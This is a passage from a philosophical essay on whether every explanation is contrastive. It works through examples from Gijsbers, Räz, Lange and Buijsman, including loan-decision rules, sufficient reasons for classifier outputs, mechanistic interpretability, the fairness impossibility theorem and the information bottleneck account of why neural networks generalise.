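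In 1981, Peter Railton called such a complete account an "ideal explanatory text". The text for an event contains the entire history that led up to the event, with the laws that connect the steps. Lewis had a similar idea that covers only the causal history. Nobody can write such a text, because it would be enormous and nobody knows everything that belongs in it. So nobody has ever given a non-contrastive explanation in Gijsbers's sense.

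One might object that this standard is absurd. We can explain why someone burned his hand by saying that he put it in a fire, without going back to the Big Bang. Perhaps an explanation is complete when it gives immediate causes that were enough to produce the event.

Gijsbers answers with an example from Gerhard Schurz. You are in your office on the third floor and see your colleague Peter fall past the window. You ask why, and someone tells you that a second ago he was falling past the fifth floor, that nothing was in the way, and that falling bodies obey the law of gravity. These facts guarantee that he would fall past your window, but you are almost as puzzled as before. You wanted to know why he was falling rather than safely inside the building. According to Gijsbers, any set of sufficient causes short of the whole history will leave some contrastive questions unanswered, so it isn't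 a complete explanation.

Gijsbers argues that nobody can give a complete answer to a contrastive question either, so the fact that people have only fragments of explanations does not show that contrastivists are right. For example, Peter was falling rather than safely inside because he had jumped from the roof. But he was also suicidal, and he had not seen a psychiatrist because he had distrusted doctors since they amputated the wrong leg. It also made a difference that no angel caught him. The list of things that made a difference has no obvious end, and it is not much shorter than the list for the plain question of why he was falling.

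A question might have a complete answer if it also specifies a contrast in the answer, though Gijsbers leaves this open. An example is "How did Peter's attitude to doctors, rather than some other attitude, lead to his falling past the window rather than being safely inside?" People rarely ask such questions, because someone who already knew which cause to ask about would usually just ask whether Peter distrusted doctors.

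Both sides can therefore say either that nobody ever really explains anything or that a partial answer is good enough. Gijsbers concludes that they agree about how the two kinds of explanation are related and which ones people actually have, and differ only over how to use the word "explanation".

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

This conclusion depends on the claim that someone who asks a question without a foil is asking for everything. But the woman may want less. On Shan's reading, she wants to know the cause or mechanism of a green flame, and she might be satisfied to hear that copper gives off green light when it burns. She declined to choose among the foils, but she didn't ask for every reason why there might have been no green flame.

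In the theatre case, a single relevant fact, such as Lipton's preference, doesn't explain why he saw *Jumpers*. This gives Gijsbers a reason to reject only the lowest standard. "I had a free evening, I wanted to see a play and I prefer contemporary ones" comes much closer to explaining the visit, though it leaves out almost all of Lipton's history.

Gijsbers's only argument against such intermediate standards is the example of the falling colleague, which can be interpreted another way. The answer about the fifth floor might be a good explanation of why Peter was outside your window at that moment, but not the explanation you were looking for. A non-contrastivist can say the same about Sutton, who explained why he robbed banks but didn't tell the priest what he wanted to know. Your remaining puzzlement shows that you wanted something else, which doesn't mean the explanation is incomplete.

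A second assumption is that the fragments belong to a whole. Garfinkel also denied that anyone can give a full explanation, but his reason was that we can't exhaust the possible contrasts, and that any decision to stop at a particular set of them is a choice of values. Gijsbers instead describes a text that is too long to write but perhaps finite.

The length of the text may not matter much, since even an endless list, such as the natural numbers, can be a definite whole. The more important question is whether Peter's entire history would itself explain his fall. Gijsbers holds that it would, and that each foil selects a part of it. A contrastivist could reply that the history is only material for explanations and explains nothing until someone asks a question that makes some of it relevant. This disagreement seems to be more than verbal.

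The assumption also fits explanations of events better than explanations of mathematical facts. Railton and Lewis describe the histories of events, which go back a very long way. A mathematical fact has no history, so showing that nobody can explain it completely requires a different argument.

The first of Shan's own two objections is that if nobody can give a non-contrastive explanation, it is hard to see what use the concept is. This isn't a serious problem, because we often understand something by comparing it with an ideal that nobody can reach. For example, no map shows everything in a city, but we still understand a street map partly by what it leaves out.

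His other objection is that actual explanations involve contrasts in the answer as well as in the question, so simply dividing them into contrastive and non-contrastive ones is of little use. He says Gijsbers thinks people usually want to explain such doubly contrastive facts, but Gijsbers says it would be a stretch to describe everyday questions this way. The objection does little to support Shan's suggestion that philosophers look for a theory of incomplete explanation without contrasts, though the suggestion may still be worth following.

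Contrastivists can also argue that their view solves other problems. Kitcher and Salmon criticised van Fraassen for letting the context determine which relation an answer must have to the fact. *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2022) responds to a similar difficulty by proposing that explanations always have contrasts as their objects, and that contrasts come in different types. The aim is to allow many kinds of explanatory relevance while giving context only a small role in deciding what is a genuine explanation. The type of contrast can then determine much of what van Fraassen left to context. The article illustrates this with an old dispute between natural theology and natural selection over the structure of honeycombs.

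If the proposal succeeds, it supports a claim like Ylikoski's, that analysing explanations as contrastive is fruitful. But the proposal assumes that every explanation has a contrast as its object. A non-contrastivist could accept the different types of contrast for questions that have a foil and still say that the question about the green flame has no foil.

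## Explaining a single output without naming an alternative

The green flame is hard to judge because nobody can list everything that made a difference to it. A simple program is easier, since we can write down its rule and its input and check whether anything is missing. Räz proposes three questions about a single output that he takes to request an explanation without a foil. The loan applicant might put them like this:

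- Why did I get this decision?
- Which input led to it?
- Which predictor function, or which model, produced it?

He is arguing against Miller's claim that all explanations are contrastive, so a single good example would be enough.

### The open question

An applicant who asks "Why did I get this decision?" names no alternative. Räz argues that her question can have a full answer, despite the objection that it is too broad, because she may only want to know about the predictor function. If the function is simple, such as a weighted sum of a few variables, a description of it is a full answer. Rule A is even simpler, and the lender can tell her that the rule approves anyone with an income above 50 and that hers is 47.

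A contrastivist would paraphrase her question as "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" The paraphrase fits well because rule A has only two outputs, so "not refused" can only mean "approved". The lender's reply fully answers the paraphrase too. Räz himself says that a question of this form can be read as being about the function's general properties. His argument therefore shows that an open question can have a complete answer, but it doesn't show that the question has no foil.

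The example counts more strongly against the older claim, from Garfinkel and van Fraassen, that such a question is ambiguous until someone supplies a foil. The applicant may be comparing her refusal with an approval, or with the loan that a colleague got under the same rule. The lender doesn't need to find out which, because stating rule A answers both questions. The lender would have to say more only if she asked why the threshold is 50.

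### Which input, and which function

Suppose the applicant earns 74, but someone typed 47 into her file. If she asks which income the lender used, the answer reveals the mistake. Räz calls her question explanatory because the input partly determines the output, and so the answer partly explains the refusal.

A contrastivist could say that she is asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and that the answer is "because your file has 47 rather than 74". This paraphrase fits if she already suspects an error, but she may just want to know what the lender has on file, in which case it adds a comparison she didn't ask for. Other possible answers to her question, such as 46 or 48, aren't foils, because a foil is an alternative to the refusal.

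The paraphrase fails here, but this helps Räz less than it may seem. He concedes that the question about the input is not a why-question, and that he must loosen his own working definition to count it as a request for explanation. A contrastivist whose claim covers only why-questions can agree that there is no foil, and add that the questioner has asked for a fact that an explanation could use. That fact is also a poor explanation by itself. If she doesn't know the rule, the answer "47" is compatible with a lender that refuses only incomes between 45 and 50.

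Räz could answer that a question's grammar should not decide whether it asks for an explanation. He also counts "Which inputs close to mine would get an approval?" as a request for explanation, and that isn't a why-question either. Anyone who rejects his example because it isn't a why-question would also have to reject the usual request for a counterfactual explanation.

"Which function produced the decision?" is not a why-question either. Räz treats it as non-contrastive because the applicant compares the function with another only in a follow-up question, once she knows what the function is. A contrastivist might paraphrase the original question as "Why did the lender refuse me using this rule rather than another?", but this adds the follow-up to it. The applicant may not know of any other rule, and the lender can answer her without mentioning one.

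The answers about the function and the input together entail the refusal. They have the form of what Hempel called a deductive-nomological explanation, in which the event follows from general laws and particular facts, and which does not require a foil. Here, rule A takes the place of a law.

The answer may still need to contain a contrast. Suppose the lender says only that it refuses anyone with an income of up to 50. This implies that the applicant is refused, but she would also be refused if the lender refused everybody, and then her income would explain nothing. The statement explains why she was refused only if the lender accepts some applicants with higher incomes. As with the enchanted salt, a contrast in the answer doesn't imply that the question had a foil.

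### What a complete description settles

Once the applicant knows rule A, she can work out the decision for any income. She would still have been refused with 49, she would have been approved with 51, and she needed a rise of more than 3 to be approved. Räz describes the relation as deductive. A complete description of the input-output pairs entails the answer to every question about a particular alternative input, so anyone who has it no longer needs separate counterfactual explanations. The description doesn't settle model or data contrasts, because it doesn't include what another recipe or another set of past cases would have produced.

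Explaining a single output without naming an alternative works only if someone can understand the whole function. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) examines how people do this. In a weighted sum, such as income minus debt, an extra unit of income has the same effect everywhere, so someone who understands the function at one point understands all of it. But someone who knows a decision tree's output in one region can't infer its output in another. People understand a small tree from the top down, by seeing how a few yes-or-no questions divide up the possible inputs.

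Räz finds that a function becomes harder to grasp as it takes more inputs, as the model grows, as the effect of a single input follows a more complicated curve, and as the inputs interact in more complicated ways. Deep neural networks do badly in all four respects. Räz doubts that we can combine the four into one measure of simplicity. A small decision tree may involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow, and someone choosing between two models may have to accept more complicated curves to get simpler interactions, or the reverse.

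He accepts that when a function is too complex to grasp, we have to fall back on approximations or particular counterfactuals. His clearest case of a full answer without a stated foil therefore doesn't apply to the models that people find hardest to understand.

Some philosophers deny that complexity stops us from explaining a network's output. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that we can explain an output by listing all the network's weights and connections along with the input. On their view, the output follows from the list, and a longer list is still an explanation, even if it is harder to understand.

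Páez has two objections. The first is that even if we could see every weight, we could not tell how the features of the input relate to the output, because the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others. The second is that nobody can verify the list of weights, since many different settings would fit the training data equally well. The second objection is weak, because a developer can look up the weights even if they can't be inferred from the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that researchers know every weight exactly, and they still consider the network poorly understood.

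If an explanation only has to be true and entail the output, the list of weights explains the output without a foil. Räz sets a higher standard by requiring that people be able to grasp an explanation, at least after suitable training, and he therefore denies that the entire history of an output explains it. The list of weights fails by that standard too, and so would Gijsbers's complete explanations, which nobody could ever give.

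Contrastivists can use the higher standard to argue for their view. On one account that Páez draws on, understanding something is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. If so, the applicant understands rule A partly because she can answer questions such as "what if I had earned 51?". A non-contrastivist can agree but reply that she can answer them because she knows the rule. Her ability would then be a sign that the description has explained something, rather than part of what the description describes.

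### Features that guarantee an output

An explanation can guarantee an output without describing the whole function. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, states the guarantee as follows. If the actual input is v and the output is c, a set of features X guarantees c when:

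for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then F(x) = c

X is a sufficient reason if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva treats it as an answer to "why?". For "why not?", he uses a minimal set of features Y that could change the output if they took other values while everything else stayed the same:

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and F(x) ≠ c

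We can call Y a minimal changeable set. Unlike a search for the nearest counterfactual input, this definition involves no measure of distance.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (a) and also has either savings (b) or a guarantor (c). The function is "a and (b or c)", and an applicant with all three gets the loan. The two kinds of explanation are:

- Sufficient reasons: {a, b} and {a, c}. A job and savings guarantee the loan with or without a guarantor, and a job and a guarantor guarantee it with or without savings.
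- Minimal changeable sets: {a} and {b, c}. The applicant would not have got the loan without the job, or without both the savings and the guarantor.

Each list determines the other. The minimal changeable sets are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every sufficient reason. Here, {a} contains the feature common to both reasons, and {b, c} contains one feature from each. Conversely, the sufficient reasons {a, b} and {a, c} are the minimal sets that share a feature with both {a} and {b, c}.

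This follows from the definition of a sufficient reason. If a change leaves any sufficient reason untouched, that reason still guarantees the output, so a change that alters the output must affect every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps with every sufficient reason, the features outside the set contain no complete sufficient reason and can't guarantee the output, so some change within the set will alter it. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation exchanged.

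*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers. According to Marques-Silva, it builds on Raymond Reiter's theory of how to diagnose faulty machines. That theory relates sets of parts that can't all be working properly, given the machine's behavior, to sets of parts whose failure would explain that behavior.

We can derive the sufficient reasons and the contrasts from each other, so the duality does not show that "why?" is more basic than "why not?". Even the definition of a sufficient reason relies on a comparison, because a feature belongs to the reason only if some input would get a different output once that feature is free to vary. If the lender approved everyone, no feature would meet this condition, and the only sufficient reason would be the empty set.

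Both lists can be read from a single formula. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) joins all the sufficient reasons for an output with "or" and calls the result the complete reason. For the applicant with a job, savings and a guarantor, this is "(a and b) or (a and c)", which is equivalent to "a and (b or c)". The first form shows the sufficient reasons, and the second shows the minimal changeable sets. The complete reason depends on the applicant as well as the rule. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor also gets the loan, but the complete reason is then "a and b".

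*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) explains the rejection of an application with a failed interview, a failed essay, an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average. The failed interview is enough for rejection when combined with either the failed essay or both the SAT score and the grades. Passing the interview would change the decision, but a higher SAT score would change it only with a better essay.

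Neither kind is more basic, then, but one list may be much shorter than the other. Suppose a lender has ten requirements, each of which can be met in two ways, and an applicant meets every requirement in both ways. There are ten minimal changeable sets, one for each requirement. But a sufficient reason includes one way of meeting each requirement, so there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) sufficient reasons. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially, and recommends working with the complete reason instead of listing them.

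### When the foil is one output among several

In these definitions, the foil is any output other than the actual one. This is the "rather than not" that Ruben considers redundant, so it is unsurprising that "why?" and "why not?" carry the same information. When there are more than two possible outputs, naming a particular foil makes a difference. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition of a contrast is simple to adapt to a chosen output.

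Miller's arthropod program, which returns "unknown" for any combination of features outside its table, shows what happens when the animal is a bee:

| Question | Minimal sets that are enough | Minimal changeable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Why "bee"? | All five features together | Any one of the five features |
| Why "bee" rather than "fly"? | The stinger alone, or the four wings alone | The stinger and the wings together |

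The duality holds in both rows, but the sets in the middle column guarantee different things. All five features are needed to guarantee "bee". A stinger alone guarantees that the output won't be "fly", though it could still be "unknown". The non-contrastive partner of "why bee rather than fly?" is therefore "why not fly?", not "why bee?". An answer to "why bee?" contains everything needed to answer the contrastive question, but someone would still have to pick out the relevant part.

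The duality also covers only which features matter, not which values they would need. For rule A, the sufficient reason and the minimal changeable set both consist of income, and neither contains the threshold of 50. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes weaker conditions, called general sufficient reasons, that can convey more about a decision. Similarly, the lender could say that any income of at most 50 guarantees refusal, instead of saying that an income of exactly 47 does. The weaker condition is more useful because the applicant learns the income above which refusal is no longer guaranteed.

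Even people who can read a model may need help finding sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree for noughts and crosses. For one board, the path through the tree checks five squares, but crosses in two corners are enough for the output, whatever the other three squares contain. He adds that a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions, and concludes that decision trees are hardly interpretable.

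That seems too strong as a reply to Räz, who is concerned with understanding a small tree as a whole, not with the shortest explanation of one output. But it does weaken the claim that a complete description makes other explanations superfluous, because a description may entail an answer that its reader can't easily find. A computer can find a sufficient reason quickly for decision trees, but the problem is hard in theory for decision lists, which are just as readable, though it is usually manageable in practice. When Marques-Silva wrote, no method was efficient for large neural networks.

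### How a network gets from input to output

Two models can compute the same predictor function in different ways, so even a complete description of the function leaves out how the model reached its output. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, tries to explain this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanations in this field partly by their form. Such an explanation must go step by step from the input to the output, without unexplained gaps, and its steps must match what happens inside the model. The definition doesn't mention a foil.

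A very small network from Marques-Silva can illustrate this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that computes:

h = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0)

The network returns 1 if the unit's output, h, is greater than 0, and otherwise returns 0. For the inputs 1 and 0, the unit adds them to get 1, subtracts 0.5, and passes on 0.5. Since 0.5 is greater than 0, the network returns 1. This explanation is complete and mentions no other input or output. It also describes how the network computes its output, which the function doesn't specify. Another network could return 1 for the same inputs by taking the larger of the two instead of adding them.

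Before explaining an output of a large network, researchers have to find out what its units represent, and their evidence often comes from pairs of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. Researchers must also be able to make the model respond to an input that lacks the property as if it had it, by copying in activity from an input that does.

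We can try the copying test on the small network, using the property "at least one input is 1". When both inputs are 0, h is 0 and the network returns 0. If we copy the value 0.5 from the earlier run into this one, the network returns 1, as though one of the inputs had been 1. This is good evidence about what h represents, and we could not have got it from a single run.

Using comparisons to discover an explanation need not make the explanation contrastive, though a contrastivist might conclude that it does. Doctors may learn what a drug does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and still explain one patient's recovery by describing how the drug acted in her body. A better contrastivist argument is that "h was 0.5, so the network returned 1" explains the output only because the output would have been different if h had been 0. But this again places the contrast in the explanans,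 and someone who asks how the network got from its input to its output has still not named a foil.

The choice of input pairs matters even if the final explanation doesn't mention them. Suppose we had compared the input (1, 0) only with (0, 1). The value of h is 0.5 in both cases, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing, and we might have concluded that the unit is unimportant. This error would be obvious with one unit but might go unnoticed with millions. A mechanistic explanation may need no foil, but readers should still know which inputs the researchers compared before they rely on it.

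Even a correct account of a model's mechanism explains only part of what a chatbot writes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict such explanations to the model itself, which excludes the program that draws each word from the model's probabilities. Páez doubts that the steps in the mechanism are causal, because the units exchange numbers rather than physical quantities. If he is right, the account of the small network is a mathematical explanation, but it still has no foil.

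### What a fixed contrast leaves out

Räz has another reason to resist contrastivism that doesn't depend on finding an explanation without a foil. He objects that asking about nearby incomes means assuming rule A. This objection applies to contrasts in general, because each one rules out in advance some answers that an open question would allow.

A contrastivist can reply that the applicant only needs another contrast. She can ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and let the rule vary instead of her income. The foil is "approved" in both cases, so the choice of rule was excluded because rule A was held fixed, not because of the foil. Räz argues for the open question on the grounds that it covers more of the possible contrasts. A contrastivist could accept this and still hold that each answer has a contrast.

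The reply helps only someone who knows what to ask. The applicant may never have considered that two rules could fit the past cases equally well, so she can't ask for a comparison between them. If the lender's standard letter always reports the nearest approved income, she may not realize that the rule was open to question. Räz's warning is convincing as advice about such letters, though it doesn't show that some explanations lack a foil.

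An open question such as "Why did I get this decision?" doesn't protect a loan applicant, because it lets the lender choose what to mention. The lender could truthfully answer, "You were refused because your income is 47," which reveals nothing about the rule. If she wants to challenge the rule, she does better to ask which function produced the decision.

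## Explaining general facts about learning by mathematics

The loan applicant asks about one decision, but researchers also ask questions about whole classes of models, such as why no imperfect risk score can be fair in several ways at once, or why large neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. Räz calls the answers theoretical explanations, and many of them rely on mathematics. They are a good test of contrastivism because a mathematical fact could not have been otherwise, so an explanation that rests on one may have no possible foil.

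### Twenty-three strawberries

A mother tries and fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. According to Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, she failed because 23 is not divisible by three.

Another of his examples is the puzzle of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land and nobody ever managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Someone on such a walk enters each area as often as she leaves it, except where she starts and ends, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas of Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. This explains why everyone failed, but it is not a causal explanation. The explanation would have been causal if they had failed because a gunman was guarding one of the bridges.

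Lange concludes that such an explanation shows a fact to be more necessary than any causal law could make it. He counts this against Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. He later called explanations of this kind "explanations by constraint".

The foil in "Why did the mother fail rather than succeed?" is useless on Hitchcock's analysis, because she could not have divided 23 strawberries evenly among three children. If we assume that she either failed or succeeded, the probability that she failed is 1, whatever else we learn about her. Changing the number of strawberries gives a better contrast, since with 24 she could have given each child eight. But Lange treats the numbers as part of the task that the question is about. If the asker does too, a mother with 24 strawberries has a different task, and only the arithmetic is left to vary.

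### A test that can't be fair in three ways

The same problem arises with predictions. Suppose a medical test looks for carriers of a disease. Of 100 women, 50 are carriers, and of 100 men, 20 are. In each group the test finds 80% of the carriers and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers whom the test flags | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Non-carriers whom the test flags | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
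| Carriers among the people it flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The error rates are the same for both sexes, but a positive result is right 80% of the time for women and only 50% of the time for men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that conflicts of this kind are almost unavoidable. Their theorem is about scores that estimate a person's probability of being, for example, a carrier. It involves three conditions:

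- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 0.8, 80% are carriers, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** non-carriers have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** carriers have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of carriers.

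The proof is short. Let x be the average score of non-carriers and y the average score of carriers. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for women and men. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of carriers in it. For the groups above, this gives:

women: 50x + 50y = 50

men: 80x + 20y = 20

The equation for women simplifies to x + y = 1 and the one for men to 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every non-carrier then scores 0 and every carrier scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and other values of x and y would satisfy both.

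A doctor could calibrate the test by giving different scores to women and men. A positive result would count as 0.8 for a woman and 0.5 for a man, and a negative result as 0.2 for a woman and about 0.06 for a man. But then carriers would average 0.68 among women and 0.41 among men, so the scores would no longer be balanced.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any scores, including those from human judgement. It helps explain the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Critics objected that its errors were unbalanced between black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both could be right, and if the base rates differ, no imperfect tool could satisfy both. The theorem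 doesn't explain why COMPAS was calibrated rather than balanced, though. That question has an ordinary foil, and the answer depends on how the developers designed the tool.

Buijsman uses the theorem as an example of explanation by constraint, but instead of calibration he lists an equal chance of a positive prediction in each group, which Kleinberg and colleagues call statistical parity and treat separately. His three conditions also conflict when base rates differ, but with different exceptions. A perfect test would flag 50% of the women and 20% of the men, so it meets the original conditions but not his. A test that flags 30% of people at random meets his conditions because it treats everyone alike, but its positive results would be correct for only half of the women and a fifth of the men it flags.

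### Trained models as mathematical objects

Buijsman claims more broadly that a trained model is a mathematical object, so strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. He gives two reasons. First, researchers define and analyse models as functions fitted to data, and they usually want to understand the function rather than the chip that computes it. Second, a model is software, which he takes to be an abstract specification that many computers can carry out.

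When the lender's computer applies rule A to an income of 47, electrical events in the machine cause the word "refused" to appear. If a faulty chip made it display "approved", rule A would still give "refused" for that income. The machine can therefore give a different output from the function, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. This supports Buijsman's claim about functions, but an applicant who receives a letter by mistake needs to know about the faulty chip.

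Buijsman relies on counterfactual dependence instead of causes. The output depends on the input, and the function depends on the training data and procedure. He argues that changes to the input, data or procedure can meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we remove the word "cause" from them. If he is right, Miller's definition of a contrastive explanation can keep its variables and equations even if they don't describe causes.

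Some counterfactuals about mathematics have an impossible antecedent, as in "if 2 + 2 had been 5". To assess these, Buijsman adopts a proposal by Baron, Colyvan and Ripley. A standard test for counterfactuals checks whether the consequent is true in the situations most similar to ours in which the antecedent is true. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley extend this test to include impossible situations.

Most questions about a model don't need this extension, because we need impossible situations only when we vary the mathematics itself. The antecedent of "If her income had been 51, rule A would have approved her" is possible, and anyone can check the claim by running the program. The same goes for different training data, since the lender could have had other past cases.

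### Which way the explanation runs

Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that counterfactual dependence can hold in both directions even when explanation holds in only one. The mother's 23 strawberries explain why each of the three children could get seven with two left over, but the leftovers don't explain why she had 23. Yet if each child had got eight with none left over, she would have had 24.

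One reply is that the reverse counterfactuals are indefinite, because many starting points could lead to the same changed result. Buijsman reports Lange's answer that they become definite once we specify enough of the situation. Buijsman finds the same in machine learning, where a search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the desired output and, with a suitable distance measure, leads to a unique input.

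His own solution uses the order in which a program runs. The program needs the training data before it can fit the model, and the input before it can compute the output. If someone changes "refused" to "approved" while rule A is running, the applicant's income stays at 47. This is a sensible answer for programs, but the direction comes from the machines that run them.

Buijsman admits that it doesn't work for the fairness theorem, which has no steps to run. If an imperfect test meets all three of the original conditions, women and men must have equal base rates, but the test doesn't explain why the disease is equally common in both. Buijsman concludes that different kinds of non-causal explanation may get their direction from different sources. Here, a plausible source is that people are carriers before anyone tests them. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*,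 instead attributes the direction to the theoretical context in which someone offers the explanation.

The problem also affects accounts that aren't counterfactual. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's 2013 account fails to secure the right direction in any of his examples. Necessity alone might not be enough. If a mother shared her strawberries equally among three children, it is just as necessary that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had.

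### If the theorem had been false

Buijsman suggests that things would presumably have been different without the constraint in the fairness theorem. If so, a contrastivist could say that the medical test fails one of the conditions because the theorem is true rather than false.

This isn't a real contrast. The theorem rules out every imperfect test that meets all three conditions when base rates differ. If it were false, at least one such test would exist, but it needn't be this one. To reach the foil, we would also have to decide what else changes. The proof uses only simple arithmetic, so some of that arithmetic would have to fail, and similarity to our own situation gives little guidance about which part. *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics* (Lange 2021) raises several other difficulties for the idea that a proof explains a theorem by showing how things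 would have been different.

A better contrast keeps the theorem fixed and varies the base rates, much as we can keep rule A fixed and vary an applicant's income. If 50 of the men had been carriers instead of 20, the same test would have been right for 40 of the 50 men it flagged, exactly as it was for the women. So a contrastivist can say that this particular test is less reliable for men because fewer of them are carriers.

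But someone may ask the general question, "Why can no imperfect test meet all three conditions when base rates differ?" The different base rates are part of this question, so we can't vary them without asking a different one. The only foil left is that some imperfect test meets all three conditions, which is impossible. A contrastivist may still add "rather than some test meeting them" to keep the theory uniform, but this adds nothing to the question.

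This makes the general question a better example of non-contrastive explanation than the green flame, because the theorem has no history and its proof takes a few lines. One could still ask why arithmetic is as it is, so even this answer may not be complete by Gijsbers's standard. The proof also compares two cases, since the two equations coincide when base rates are equal and have only one common solution when the rates differ. But this contrast is part of the answer, and the question still has no possible foil.

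### Why large networks generalise

Other general facts about learning do have a possible foil. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and so does badly on new cases. Deep networks often have so many parameters relative to their training data that one would expect them to overfit, but many generalise well, meaning they also perform well on new data. Räz asks why they generalise "as opposed to overfitting". He also suggests a contrast between the kinds of data on which deep networks do well and those on which they do badly.

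Researchers can produce overfitting in experiments, so it is a useful foil as well as a possible one. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, whatever explains why networks generalise rather than overfit must be missing or different in networks that overfit.

One proposed explanation is the information bottleneck theory, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied to deep networks in 2017. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each layer of a network, they estimated how much information its activity carries about the input and about the correct output. They reported that both amounts rise during an initial fitting phase of training, followed by a compression phase in which the layer loses information about the input but keeps the information relevant to the output. For example, an animal classifier might first represent both the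 animal and the background, then discard the background.

According to the theory, training has these two phases, compression causes good generalisation, and compression comes from the randomness of training on small samples of the data at a time. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, and found that none holds in general.

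They first reproduced the original result in a small network whose units use the tanh function, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Then they switched to ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

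They trace the drop mainly to how the information is measured. In a network without random noise, the mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite, so researchers get a finite figure by sorting each unit's activity into bins. With 30 bins, a unit that uses all of them equally carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. As training makes the weights larger, a tanh unit gives values close to −1 or 1 for most inputs, so nearly all its activity falls into the two end bins, which leaves about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values can keep spreading out. The bins aren't part of the network, so it is unclear why a drop in this figure should help the network with new data.

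Saxe and colleagues also found every combination of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| **Compresses** | Tanh network with the full training data | Tanh network with 30% of the data |
| **Does not compress** | ReLU network, and a linear network in one setting | Linear network in another setting |

By Lipton's condition, compression therefore can't be the general explanation of why networks generalise rather than overfit. At least on this measure of compression, the ReLU network is a counterexample to Buijsman's counterfactual claim that deep networks would have overfitted much more without the compression phase. Saxe and colleagues also tested the role of randomness by training networks on all the data at every step, which removes the random sampling. The tanh networks compressed just as before.

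The results do support a narrower idea. When 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, a linear network's information about those 70 rose at first and then fell, although its total information about the input did not fall. This happened while the network was learning from the other 30 inputs, not in a later phase. Saxe and colleagues add that the bottleneck principle may still be useful for networks with built-in randomness. Most of their experiments used small networks and artificial data. Such experiments can refute a general claim, but they don't show what happens in the largest models.

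Buijsman also reads the theory as an explanation by constraint, since every learning method has to trade compression against prediction. But that constraint applies equally to networks that overfit, so it can't by itself explain why some networks succeed and others overfit. The explanation also requires some fact about how the successful networks handle the trade-off.

In 2024, Räz wrote that deep learning had several promising proposals but no satisfactory explanation of why deep networks generalise. Buijsman's 2026 chapter still presents the information bottleneck as only one possible explanation. Two philosophers' chapters are limited evidence about the state of a mathematical field, but they give no reason to think anyone has settled the question.

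### What a network could do

Mathematics can explain why something is possible as well as why it is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of explaining why we can arrange 81 stamps in a 9 by 9 square. Universal approximation theorems do something similar for neural networks. According to one early version, a network with S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed range of inputs as closely as we like.

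These theorems can answer a contrastive question, such as why a network rather than a linear classifier can do a task. In Marx and colleagues' example, no linear classifier can always tell whether exactly one of two features is present, but a network with a layer of units between input and output can, because it can represent a wider range of functions.

But the same flexibility can't explain why a network generalises rather than overfits. A network that can approximate any continuous function can approximate both a curve that rises smoothly from refusal to approval around an income of 50 and one that fits the lender's six past cases but swings wildly between them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the smooth curve.

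Räz says that universal approximation theorems explain how neural networks could succeed, but not how they actually do. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The early theorems also used shallow networks whose number of parameters could grow exponentially with the number of inputs, unlike the networks people build.

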